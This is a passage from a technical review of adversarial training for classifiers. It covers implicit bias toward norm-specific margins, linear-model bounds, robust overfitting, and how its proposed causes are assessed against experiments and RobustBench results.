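Tsilivis and colleagues work out this balance for data that a linear teacher $w^\star$ labels correctly throughout every perturbation ball. If the teacher gives every perturbed point a score of at least 1, the selected solution has an $\ell_r$ norm of at most $\|w^\star\|_r$, so $\|w^\star\|_r$ can replace $1/\gamma_{r,\infty}(\varepsilon)$. The printed proposition omits this scaling, without which shrinking $w^\star$ would make the bound arbitrarily small. They call a vector dense if its $d$ entries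 are all of order 1, and $k$-sparse if only about $k$ of them are nonzero. The table gives the order of each bound, multiplied by $\sqrt n$.

| Teacher | Data | $\ell_1$ norm | $\ell_2$ norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| dense | dense | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon d$ | $d+\varepsilon d$ |
| $k$-sparse | dense | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon k$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |
| dense | $k$-sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon d$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\varepsilon d$ |
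| $k$-sparse | $k$-sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon k$ | $k+\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |

Taking $d=10{,}000$ and $k=100$ makes the differences concrete. Only the ratios are meaningful, because the table ignores constants.

When both the teacher and the data are dense, the $\ell_2$ bound is about a third of the $\ell_1$ bound without an attack, and the two bounds grow equally with $\varepsilon$. The dimension factor makes little difference here because dense inputs already have $\ell_2$ norms of order $\sqrt d$. When the teacher is sparse and the data are dense, the $\ell_1$ bound is smaller at every attack radius, by a factor of 3 without an attack and by more with one.

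When both are sparse, the $\ell_2$ bound is a third of the other bound without an attack. Its attack term is ten times larger, though, so it becomes the larger bound once the attack radius exceeds about 0.23.

For a dense teacher and sparse data, the $\ell_1$ norm is the wrong choice even under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Its bound is about 30 times larger without an attack. A sparse input gives the dense teacher a score of at most about $k$, and the attack subtracts about $\varepsilon d$ from it, so the teacher is robust only for radii up to about $k/d=0.01$. At such radii, the attack term in either bound is too small to close the gap.

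Tsilivis and colleagues ran simulations with Gaussian data under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. They compared gradient descent, coordinate descent, and gradient descent on a diagonal linear network, which favours a small $\ell_1$ norm. For each dataset, they ran coordinate descent on clean data to find the maximum margin $\gamma_\infty$, then trained adversarially with attack radii set to fractions of $\gamma_\infty$. In the dense case, the teacher and the inputs each had 512 nonzero entries. The three methods generalised about equally well without an attack. With adversarial training at a quarter of $\gamma_\infty$ and few training examples, the gap in robust accuracy between training and test data was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent.

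The bounds don't predict this, since they slightly favour the $\ell_2$ norm in the dense case. The ratio $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ may explain it. A solution of smallest $\ell_1$ norm needs at most as many nonzero weights as there are training examples, so with 64 examples its ratio is at most 8. Gradient descent spreads the weights over all coordinates, and for 512 Gaussian-looking weights the ratio is about 18. Relative to the score's natural spread, the attack therefore moves the score more than twice as far as it does for the solution of smallest $\ell_1$ norm.

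With a teacher that had 4 nonzero entries, coordinate descent and the diagonal network did better even without an attack, and adversarial training widened their lead. With a dense teacher and very sparse inputs, coordinate descent had no advantage, as the bounds predict. Coordinate descent's average advantage grew as the radius rose from zero to a quarter of $\gamma_\infty$, then shrank at larger radii, where the algorithms converge to more similar solutions. The radius was set as a fraction of each dataset's margin, so these runs do not show how robust accuracy at a fixed radius changes with more data.

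### Stopping short of the maximum margin

Even with the right norm, the classifier with the largest robust margin need not be the best on new data. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) studies adversarial logistic regression with a ridge penalty $\lambda\|w\|_2^2$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks. As $\lambda$ goes to zero, the solution approaches the robust max-margin direction, which is also the direction gradient descent converges to. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, and each label is the sign of the first coordinate, so there is no label noise.

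In an experiment with 1,000 examples in 8,000 dimensions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, lowering the ridge penalty $\lambda$ well past the point where the classifier resisted the attack on every training example substantially raised both its clean and its robust test error. Stopping gradient descent early, with no penalty, had a similar effect to a positive $\lambda$. The paper has no proof for early stopping, but for the ridge penalty it derives exact formulas for both errors in the limit where $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion and the radius shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. Evaluated numerically, the formulas show that a penalised solution does better than the max-margin one, and simulations with 1,000 examples follow the predicted curves.

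Noise introduced by the attack does not explain these results. About 8% of the inputs have a first coordinate smaller than 0.1 in absolute value, so the attack can push them across the true boundary during training. Donhauser and colleagues repeated the analysis with attacks that leave the first coordinate unchanged and got very similar results.

They explain the effect by the difference between the average margin and the smallest one. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, and the logistic loss is then almost linear, so training maximises the average worst-case score:

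$$\Big\langle w,\ \frac1n\sum_iz_i\Big\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1 .$$

For weights of fixed length, the maximiser is the mean of the $z_i$ with every coordinate moved towards zero by $\varepsilon$, stopping at zero. In the experiment, the first coordinate of this mean is about 0.80, and the other 7,999 are noise of size about 0.03. Shrinking by 0.1 leaves 0.70 in the first coordinate and sets all but about a dozen of the others to zero, with those dozen left at around 0.01. The resulting classifier puts nearly all its weight on the first coordinate and makes about 2% errors on clean inputs.

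The robust max-margin classifier has to satisfy every training example separately, including the roughly 80 whose first coordinate is so small that the attack can reverse its sign. It can fit those examples only by using irrelevant coordinates, which raises $\|w\|_1/\|w\|_2$ and makes the classifier easier to attack on new inputs. In the simulations, this ratio rose and fell with the robust error as $\lambda$ changed.

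Wrong training labels can make the solution more robust. When Donhauser and colleagues flipped enough labels that no linear classifier could resist the attack on all the training data, the solution without a penalty became more robust than the max-margin solution for correct labels. They do not recommend flipping labels, because a well-chosen ridge penalty always did better.

The same thing happens in linear regression on clean, noiseless data. Split the error of the learned weights into a part $a$ along the true weights and a part $b$ perpendicular to them. Under an $\ell_2$ attack that stays perpendicular to the true weights, the expected squared error is

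$$a^2+b^2+\varepsilon^2b^2+\varepsilon b\sqrt{\tfrac8\pi(a^2+b^2)} .$$

Without an attack, the two parts $a$ and $b$ count equally, and in high dimensions the best penalty is zero. The attack adds weight only to $b$. A ridge penalty reduces $b$ faster than it increases $a$, so for a large enough radius a positive penalty is better than none.

### When fitting noise does little harm

Chen and colleagues, whose result on mislabelled clusters the previous section introduced, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. If the cluster centres are $\pm\mu$ and a small constant fraction $\eta$ of the labels is wrong, the robust test error in the limit of adversarial training under $\ell_p$ attacks with $p\le2$ is at most

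$$\eta+\exp\left(-C'\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2-4\varepsilon\|\mu\|_{p^*}}{(C''+\varepsilon)\sqrt d}-\varepsilon\right)^2\right)$$

for constants $C'$ and $C''$. The fraction is a lower estimate of how many standard deviations separate each cluster centre from the decision boundary, and the attack uses up $\varepsilon$ of them. For finite $p$ above 2, the attack uses up $\varepsilon\,d^{1/p^*-1/2}$ instead, so the permitted radius is smaller.

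The two analyses differ in almost every assumption.

| | Donhauser and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | one Gaussian cloud, with the true boundary through its centre | two separate clusters |
| Signal | one coordinate of variance 1 | $\|\mu\|_2$ grows faster than $d^{1/4}$ |
| Dimension | fixed multiple of $n$ | above order $n^2\log n$ |
| Training labels | all correct | a fraction $\eta$ wrong |
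| Radius | of order $1/\sqrt d$ | constant for $p\le2$, of order $\|\mu\|_2/d^{1/p^*}$ for larger $p$ |
| Standard of comparison | the best ridge penalty | the label noise rate $\eta$ |

The strength of the signal matters most. As in the cluster example, the classifier can fit each training point through that point's own noise, which takes little weight because there are so many dimensions. Chen and colleagues prove that the losses of the different examples stay within a constant factor of each other throughout training. No example dominates, so the max-margin solution stays close to a plain average of the examples, which points towards $\mu$ if the signal is strong enough. In the model of Donhauser and colleagues, the signal does not grow with the dimension and many inputs lie close to the true boundary, so fitting every example takes much more weight.

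In Chen and colleagues' simulations, robust test error depended on the strength of the signal, $\|\mu\|_2$. They trained on 50 examples with 10% wrong labels, using an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.1 and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 0.01. Training error reached zero in every setting. As the dimension $d$ grew, robust test error fell steadily towards 10% with $\|\mu\|_2=d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, but fell at first and then rose with $\|\mu\|_2=d^{0.2}$.

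The standard of comparison also matters, because a classifier can be near-optimal at a small radius and still be worse than a regularised one. The table compares the max-margin solution with the average of the $z_i$, which one gradient step from zero gives. It uses the earlier cluster example, where 10% of the labels are wrong, and $\ell_2$ attacks on new inputs.

| Attack radius on new inputs | Errors of the average | Errors of the max-margin solution |
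|---|---|---|
| 0 | almost none | almost none |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 11% | 56% |

These errors are measured against the true class. At radius 0 or 2, the difference is negligible compared with the 10% of wrong labels, so fitting the noise is benign in the sense of Chen and colleagues. At radius 5, stopping after one step is far better, as Donhauser and colleagues' argument suggests, and the two results are compatible.

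Neither result shows that fitting the training data is harmful in itself. Donhauser and colleagues analyse the interpolator that gradient descent selects, but an $\ell_1$ bias would better suit their true weights, which have a single nonzero entry. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (2026) similarly notes that earlier theoretical results do not rule out other interpolators that generalise more robustly. Hao and Zhang attribute the vulnerability of the smallest-norm interpolator in regression to label noise, because fitting the noise makes the learned function steep.

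### Which norm is best at a given radius

*On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024; published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026) replaces the bounds with exact predictions. It studies adversarial training with a penalty $\lambda\|w\|_r^r$ on standard Gaussian inputs, with possibly noisy labels from a linear teacher. The number of examples $n$ and the dimension $d$ grow together at a fixed ratio $\alpha=n/d$. In this limit, the errors depend on only three numbers: the overlap between the learned weights and the teacher, the $\ell_2$ norm of the learned weights, and their dual norm. A small system of scalar equations determines all three, so they can be computed without solving the training problem itself.

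Robust error is the sum of clean error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right without the attack but wrong under it. Without label noise, the clean error is $\theta/\pi$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the learned weights and the teacher. The boundary error depends on that angle and on the quantity $t$ from the start of this section. At a fixed $t$, better alignment lowers the clean error and raises the boundary error, since more inputs are correct before the attack, but robust error still falls. The printed remark reverses the directions of the changes in clean and boundary error.

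One study compared penalties with $r=1$, 2 and 3 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, each with its best $\lambda$. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions with 10 random seeds accompany the theory, with an attack radius of 0.2 in units of $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.006 per coordinate. With few examples per dimension (small $\alpha$), the $\ell_1$ penalty ($r=1$) gave the lowest robust error. Its advantage came entirely from the boundary error, which goes to zero with $\alpha$ only for $r=1$.

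With extremely few examples, the $\ell_1$ penalty's advantage has little practical value because the classifier does no better than chance on clean inputs. Both penalties then have 50% clean error, and by the formula the $\ell_2$ penalty adds about 6 percentage points of boundary error. The comparison is more useful across the whole range of $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon$, where the $\ell_1$ penalty does better than the $\ell_2$ penalty when the radius is large and data are scarce.

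Vilucchio and colleagues also consider attacks that can move the input further in some directions than in others. They measure the size of an attack with the norm $\sqrt{\delta^\top\Sigma\delta}$, where $\Sigma$ is a positive definite matrix. Penalising the dual norm of the weights, which replaces $\Sigma$ with $\Sigma^{-1}$, gave the lowest robust error of the penalties they compared, and its advantage grew with the attack radius.

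With as many examples as dimensions, the best penalty exponent $r$ under $\ell_\infty$ attacks falls smoothly from 2 to 1 as the attack radius grows, so at intermediate radii a value between 1 and 2 beats both. This does not follow from the Rademacher bounds. By analogy, steepest descent in an intermediate norm might beat both gradient descent and coordinate descent at those radii. The analogy is loose because the predictions use the best $\lambda$ for each $r$, while training to convergence corresponds to letting $\lambda$ go to zero.

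## Robust overfitting and how much the theory explains

Donhauser and colleagues' linear classifiers lost robust accuracy on new data when trained all the way to the max-margin solution. Adversarially trained deep networks show a similar decline, called robust overfitting. Late in training, their robust accuracy falls on test data while it keeps rising on training data. Implicit bias is one of several proposed causes, and experiments so far only partly support it.

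### What happens late in training

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, described robust overfitting after replicating the CIFAR10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues. They trained against $\ell_\infty$ PGD attacks of radius 8/255 and cut the learning rate at epochs 100 and 150. Robust test accuracy against ten-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while the robust training loss kept decreasing. The same pattern appeared on three other image datasets and under $\ell_2$ attacks.

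| Dataset | Attack | Best robust test accuracy | Robust test accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% |
| CIFAR10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% |
| CIFAR100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% |
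| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, 76/255 | 37.0% | 5.2% |

Rice and colleagues continued training publicly released ImageNet models, and the final $\ell_\infty$ figure fluctuated by about 9 points over the last epochs. (The paper's text gives the last radius in the table as 128/255.) The decline in robustness does not appear on the training data, unlike in catastrophic overfitting under FGSM.

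Schedules that lowered the learning rate more gradually gave smoother curves but didn't prevent robust overfitting, and the networks' best robust accuracy was lower than with a single sharp cut. Wider networks had better robust accuracy both at their best and at the end of training, but a large gap between the two remained at every width. The size of the attack does matter. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares radii from 2/255 to 8/255 on CIFAR10 and finds a much milder decline at 2/255.

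### Early stopping and other remedies

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which means using the network from its best point in training. Its success changed how researchers interpreted earlier progress. TRADES, a training objective that balances clean accuracy against robustness, had a reported robust accuracy of 56.6% on CIFAR10, which looked like a substantial improvement over PGD training. Rice and colleagues reached 57.7% using PGD training with early stopping, on the same architecture and against the same 20-step attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy dropped from 55.9% to 49.4%.

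Choosing the stopping point by test accuracy leaks information from the test set, so they also chose it using 1,000 held-out training images, which barely lowered test accuracy. They then compared early stopping with other standard remedies, each at its best setting, on an 18-layer residual network.

| Remedy | Best robust accuracy | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping with held-out images | 53.3% | 53.1% |
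| $\ell_1$ penalty on the weights | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty on the weights | 53.6% | 44.8% |
| Cutout (blanking out part of each image) | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup (training on blends of two images) | 53.7% | 50.9% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 59.8% | 52.9% |

Only the extra images clearly beat early stopping alone, and only when combined with it, because accuracy varied a lot from epoch to epoch. The $\ell_2$ penalty result fits the linear theory poorly. In Donhauser and colleagues' model, a well-chosen ridge penalty helped about as much as early stopping, but in these networks the penalty left most of the decline.

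Later work has added stronger data augmentation and methods that favour flat solutions, meaning weights around which the loss rises slowly. One such method, adversarial weight perturbation, perturbs the weights as well as the inputs during training. Xu and Zhang (2024, revised 2026) report in *How Learning Dynamics Drive Adversarially Robust Generalization?* that it improves robust generalisation but leaves the training loss high, possibly because the penalty is too strong.

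### A late effect of implicit bias

Implicit bias can explain robust overfitting only if some networks that fit the attacked training data generalise robustly while others do not, and if training drifts from the robust networks to the others. *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* (2024) establishes the first condition by constructing infinitely many over-parameterised networks that have arbitrarily small adversarial training error and still achieve good robust accuracy on new data. The result holds under conditions on the quality and separation of the data and on the size of the perturbation. It proves that such networks exist, but not which of them training reaches.

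The main evidence for the second ingredient is an experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer and no bias terms to tell handwritten 2s from 7s under $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 0.2. Some runs used gradient descent, and others used a version of sign descent that moves every weight by the same fixed amount at each step. The setup was otherwise identical, with ten PGD steps per attack, a constant learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and every training image in each update. The training sets were small random subsets, with 100 images in the runs plotted in the paper's appendix.

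Gradient descent and sign descent both reached 100% robust training accuracy, but sign descent's final robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher on average over three random seeds. Robust test accuracy declined late in training with gradient descent but not with sign descent. Without an attack, the two optimizers generalised about equally well.

This shows that the optimizer can determine whether robust overfitting occurs when the data, network and attack are held fixed, but it doesn't show that a margin in some norm is the reason. Under the linear theory, sign descent should do worse against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Also, at a constant learning rate, gradient descent slows down as the loss falls and this version of sign descent does not, so the two runs can be at very different stages after the same number of steps. Tsilivis and colleagues call a link between implicit bias and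 robust overfitting only plausible.

In their convolutional networks for all ten digits, the order reversed, and gradient descent generalised better than sign descent. Its lead grew with larger attack radii and fewer training images. These networks have bias terms, so the theorems for homogeneous networks don't cover them. Tsilivis and colleagues compared the runs at the first epoch in which the training loss fell below 0.001, or below 0.1 in the harder settings. That makes the comparison fairer, but a loss of 0.1 is far from the vanishing loss that the margin theorems assume. The reversal still supports the general claim that the optimizer matters more under attack, but it also means that nobody can yet use the theory to predict which optimizer will do better.

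The timing of robust overfitting is also hard for the theory to explain. In Rice and colleagues' experiments, robust test accuracy starts to fall while the robust training loss is still substantial and robust training error is still shrinking. The KKT theorem for homogeneous networks requires the network to fit every attacked training example, so it does not cover the start of this decline.

The learning rate schedule makes the mismatch clearer. Gradient flow measures time by the sum of the step sizes. In the usual CIFAR10 schedule, the first 100 epochs at a rate of 0.1 contribute 10 units, while the next 50 at 0.01 and the last 50 at 0.001 together contribute 0.55. By this measure, about 95% of training is over when robust accuracy begins to decline. In gradient flow, cutting the learning rate only slows movement along the same path, so a slow drift towards a limit direction should become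 even slower after the cut. Something outside the gradient-flow theory must explain why accuracy jumps and then falls after the cut.

A better test would continue training from the best checkpoint of a single run with several optimizers and compare the results at equal training loss. If implicit bias causes the decline, robust test accuracy should differ according to the margin each optimizer tends to maximize.

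### Memorising hard examples

*On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2023), by Binghui Li and Yuanzhi Li, starts from the large gap between the clean and robust test accuracy of adversarially trained networks. Li and Li propose that the network learns features that work on clean data and also memorises the attacked training examples. This memorisation could raise robust training accuracy without improving robustness on new data.

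A simple construction shows how the two can coexist. Let $c(x)$ be a classifier that is accurate on clean data but not robust. For each training example $i$, let $b_i(x)$ be a bump that equals 1 throughout the perturbation ball around $x_i$ and 0 a short distance outside it. If the balls are far enough apart, the function

$$c(x)+B\sum_i y_i\,b_i(x)$$

classifies every attacked training example correctly once $B$ exceeds the largest value of $|c|$ on the balls. A new input almost never lands on a bump, so clean and robust test accuracy are simply those of $c$.

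This explains a gap between training and test accuracy but not a fall in test accuracy, because adding more bumps doesn't change the network's output on new inputs. (Li and Li use "robust overfitting" for the gap, whereas Rice and colleagues use it for the fall.) For test accuracy to fall, memorisation has to change the output away from the bumps. That is quite plausible, because a ReLU unit responds on a whole half-space, not on a small ball, and fitting the hardest examples had this effect in Donhauser and colleagues' linear model.

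*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) links robust overfitting to hard examples, arguing that they become harder to learn as the attack radius grows and that adversarial training learns them mainly by memorising them. Regularizing these examples improved robustness. The milder decline at small radii is consistent with this account and with the others. Tsilivis and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer also matters more at larger radii, so the effect of the radius does not show which of the two explanations is right.

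It is less clear that the hardest examples cause robust overfitting. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* points instead to examples that the network already predicts with high confidence. In ordinary training, experiments that removed these examples after the first learning rate cut suggested that continuing to learn from them can harm generalisation. In adversarial training, the network becomes highly confident on the clean and attacked versions of an image at the same time. The two explanations are compatible if the confident examples include hard ones that the network has just memorised.

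Memorising the training set is not enough to cause the decline in robust test accuracy, at least in a small network. In the experiment on 2s and 7s, both optimizers fitted all the attacked training data, but only gradient descent lost robust test accuracy. Which examples the network memorises, and how, may still matter, and here the memorisation and implicit-bias explanations begin to overlap. The cleanest way to separate them would be to remove the hard examples and see whether the optimizers still differ, but it is unclear whether anyone has done this.

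### Returning to the clean solution

*Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs* (2023), by Shaopeng Fu and Di Wang, studies very wide networks in the lazy regime. For the squared loss, they derive a closed-form description of the network throughout adversarial training. They conclude that long adversarial training returns the network to the function that clean training would have produced, so the network loses its robustness.

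The reason lies in the attack, which Fu and Wang model with steps proportional to the raw gradient. For the squared loss $\frac12(f(x)-y)^2$, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$(f(x)-y)\,\nabla_xf(x).$$

When the error $f(x)-y$ shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the same number of attack steps produces a perturbation about a hundredth as large. Once the network fits the clean images exactly, the attack doesn't move them, and training stops. Raw-gradient attacks on the small four-unit network weakened in a similar way. FGSM and the usual form of PGD avoid this problem.

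On this account, a network that returns to the clean solution should also lose its robustness on the training images. Under implicit bias, the network keeps classifying all the attacked training images correctly and gets worse only on new ones. Rice and colleagues' results support implicit bias on this point, because robust training loss kept falling. Their CIFAR10 network still had 48.6% robust test accuracy at the end, whereas clean-trained networks have almost none. The $\ell_2$ result on ImageNet, where 5.2% robust accuracy remained, is closer to a full return, but the falling training loss is evidence against one there too.

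Tian and Mao (2025), in *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, incidentally ran a more direct test of Fu and Wang's mechanism, under which robustness should first appear and then fade. They trained CIFAR10 networks with raw-gradient attacks and measured the error under ordinary PGD, which uses the sign of the gradient. That error stayed high throughout training, on both training and test images. The comparison is imperfect because their networks are not in the lazy regime, but it suggests that a fading attack makes training weak from the start and does not produce the late decline.

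### Stability and the sign function in PGD

An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example hardly changes the loss of the trained model on any input. If the change is at most $\rho$ on average, the expected gap between test and training loss is also at most $\rho$. *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to study robust overfitting. Its results suggest that when the number of training steps $T$ is large, robust test accuracy falls with the radius $\varepsilon$ at a rate between $\varepsilon\sqrt T$ and $\varepsilon T$. In their theory, early stopping, cyclic learning rates and averaging the weights over time make training more stable. Tian and Mao object that these bounds don't vanish as the training set grows.

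Tian and Mao's own bound depends on how much the attack changes when the weights change slightly, which they call its expansiveness. When expansiveness is large, two networks with nearly equal weights train on quite different perturbed images, and their weights then move further apart. The sign function is the worst case, because if the gradient on a pixel moves from 0.001 to −0.001, the attack step on that pixel reverses at full size. Tian and Mao replaced the sign with $\tanh(\gamma g)$, a smooth function of the gradient $g$. With $\gamma=10$, the same change moves the step only from 0.01 to −0.01 of its full size.

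In their CIFAR10 experiments, robust overfitting appeared at $\gamma=10^5$, which nearly gives the sign function, but not at $\gamma=10$. As $\gamma$ fell, the gap between training and test error shrank steadily and clean test error improved. They concluded that the sign function is an important cause of robust overfitting.

However, the experiment makes the attack far weaker as well as smoother. With $\gamma=10$ and gradients of around 0.001, each attack step is only 1% of its full length. Consistent with this, ordinary PGD still fooled the trained networks on their own training images. One would expect any weak attack to cause less overfitting, just as Rice-style training overfits less at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255.

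Their second experiment has a similar problem. They replaced the sign step with the steepest-ascent step in an $\ell_p$ norm, which is the sign step when $p=\infty$, and still projected onto the $\ell_\infty$ ball. The generalisation gap grew with $p$ and exceeded 30 percentage points for nearly all $p\ge1.3$, while $p=1$ generalised well. Tian and Mao link this to a lower bound on how abruptly the step can change, which rises with $p$. But the step for $p=1$ isn't smooth either, and a lower bound can't show that it is. It changes only the pixel value with the largest gradient, so when two values tie for largest, a tiny change in the gradient moves the whole step from one to the other. A simpler reason for the small gap at $p=1$ is that changing one of 3,072 input values at a time is a very weak attack.

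The bound itself is too loose to settle the matter. For general losses it is proportional to

$$\frac1n\sum_{t=0}^{T}(2+aq)^t,$$

where $q$ is the expansiveness of the training attack and $a$ depends on the smoothness of the loss. Even with $q=0$, which is ordinary training, the sum is about $2^{T+1}$. For 200 epochs on CIFAR10 in batches of 128, that is a number with more than 23,000 digits. Tian and Mao acknowledge that an upper bound may be inadequate to explain poor generalisation, but they think that their experiments make up for this.

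The attack's sign function is neither necessary for robust overfitting nor enough to guarantee it. Rice and colleagues also saw robust overfitting under $\ell_2$ attacks, which usually normalise the gradient instead of taking its signs. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments on small networks, changing the optimizer while keeping the attack the same removed the overfitting. The opposite test would keep the optimizer and make the attack smoother without weakening it. Tian and Mao's experiments come close, but they don't match the attacks for strength.

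### Learning rate, curvature and noise

Xu and Zhang address the question that the gradient-flow theory leaves open, which is why the decline follows a cut in the learning rate. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a random batch, and this noise keeps the weights moving around within a cloud of nearby values. Xu and Zhang bound the average robust test loss over the cloud. One term in the bound adds up, over the steepest directions of the loss, the curvature $\lambda$ times the variance $\sigma^2$ of the weights in that direction. Once the cloud has settled, this product is

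$$\lambda\sigma^2=\frac{\eta}{1-\kappa}\cdot\frac{\gamma}{2-\eta\lambda/(1+\kappa)},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\kappa$ the momentum coefficient and $\gamma$ the variance of the gradient noise in that direction.

The formula needs $\lambda<2(1+\kappa)/\eta$, because at higher curvature the steps overshoot and the weights fly away. With $\kappa=0.9$ the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. A high learning rate therefore keeps training out of sharply curved regions. Xu and Zhang argue that lowering the adversarial loss far enough requires high curvature. Their account of robust overfitting then runs as follows:

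1. Before the first cut, the limit of 38 holds the curvature down, and the robust loss levels off.
2. The cut divides $\eta$ by ten while $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ are still about the same, so the product $\lambda\sigma^2$ drops about tenfold. Test accuracy jumps.
3. The lower rate lets the weights move into more sharply curved regions. Curvature and noise both grow, the product rises again, and test accuracy falls.

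They measured the largest curvatures and the noise in an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR10 for 200 epochs. Between epochs 100 and 150 of adversarial training, the curvatures rose about fourfold and the noise about twofold. In ordinary training, both also rose after the first step-size cut but fell almost to zero after the second. Ordinary training doesn't show the same decline in test performance. Adversarial weight perturbation held both curvature and noise down and improved robust generalisation. Feng and Paudice also study how curvature changes in adversarially trained networks, and compare it with the "edge of stability" in ordinary training, where the largest curvature hovers near the limit set by the step size.

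The measurements fit the timing well, but the bound explains less than it seems to. The term with $\lambda\sigma^2$ comes from expanding the average training loss over the cloud, and that average falls throughout the period. The gap between test and training loss is bounded by a separate penalty for how far the cloud has moved from a fixed reference distribution, and Xu and Zhang report that the main component of this penalty stayed roughly constant within each stage. Their comparison also omits the training loss at the centre of the cloud. When that loss is included, the bound need not rise when test error does. Curvature alone also has little influence in the formula. Far from the limit, $\lambda\sigma^2$ is close to $\eta\gamma/(2(1-\kappa))$, which doesn't depend on $\lambda$, and doubling the noise brings the term back to only a fifth of its level before the cut.

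Curvature may still be part of the cause, since the intervention that reduces it also reduces overfitting. Training without batch noise or learning rate cuts would separate this account from implicit bias. Xu and Zhang's variance term would then be zero, so their mechanism predicts no decline, but the optimizer's bias toward certain solutions would remain. Tsilivis and colleagues ran gradient descent on 2s and 7s with every training image in each step and a constant learning rate, and their networks still overfitted. Noise and learning rate cuts are therefore not necessary for robust overfitting in a small network on a small dataset. On CIFAR10, where the decline clearly follows the cut, they may be the main cause.

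## What adversarial training of large networks reaches in practice

The theorem for homogeneous networks applies only once the network classifies every attacked training example correctly. The most robust published networks probably never reach that point. They train on hundreds of millions of images, most of which they see only once or twice, and they still misclassify about a quarter of test images under attack.

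### Current robust accuracy

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks image classifiers by robust accuracy on test images. Its standard test is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the network that led RobustBench's CIFAR10 list for $\ell_\infty$ attacks of radius 8/255 in April 2026. This wide residual network classifies 93.68% of clean test images correctly and 73.71% under attack.

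The second-ranked entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to the same network after training and has 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A different attack, which computes gradients through a smooth approximation of that operation, lowers this to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by this "best known" figure because defences can adapt to AutoAttack. On CIFAR100, which has 100 classes instead of 10, the top RobustBench model has only 42.66% robust accuracy against attacks of the same size.

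In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) summarises all 186 models on the leaderboard and reports how much clean accuracy they lose. The last column gives the average loss compared with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, for the models where Bunzel found a published figure for such a network.

| Dataset and attack | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost (points) |
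|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR10, $\ell_2$, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR100, $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, the average model misclassifies more than half of the test images under attack, although the attack is half as large as on CIFAR10. According to Bunzel's chart captions, the best ImageNet models reach about 64% accuracy under attack. That figure is doubtful because the captions also give 64% as the maximum for CIFAR10, while Bunzel's text lists a CIFAR10 model at 75.28%.

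### Which runs fit their perturbed data

Leaderboards list only test accuracy, so evidence about robust training accuracy must come from individual experiments. The theory's assumption clearly holds in small experiments, such as Tsilivis and colleagues', where networks reached 100% robust training accuracy on small sets of handwritten 2s and 7s. Among larger runs, those that show robust overfitting come closest to meeting it. In Rice and colleagues' runs on the 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, robust training loss kept falling long after robust test accuracy peaked. Early stopping, the usual remedy for robust overfitting, ends training before the network fits all the training data.

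The record CIFAR10 network almost certainly doesn't fit its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 500 million samples. One in eight was a real CIFAR10 image, and the rest came from 300 million images made by a generative model. The network was therefore trained on each synthetic image about 1.5 times on average, and on each real image more than a thousand times. The first time an image is used, the network's chance of classifying the attacked copy correctly is its robust accuracy on new data. If synthetic images are about as hard as real ones, the network misclassified at least a quarter of their attacked copies the first time, and it had little chance to memorise them later. It may have fitted many of the real images.

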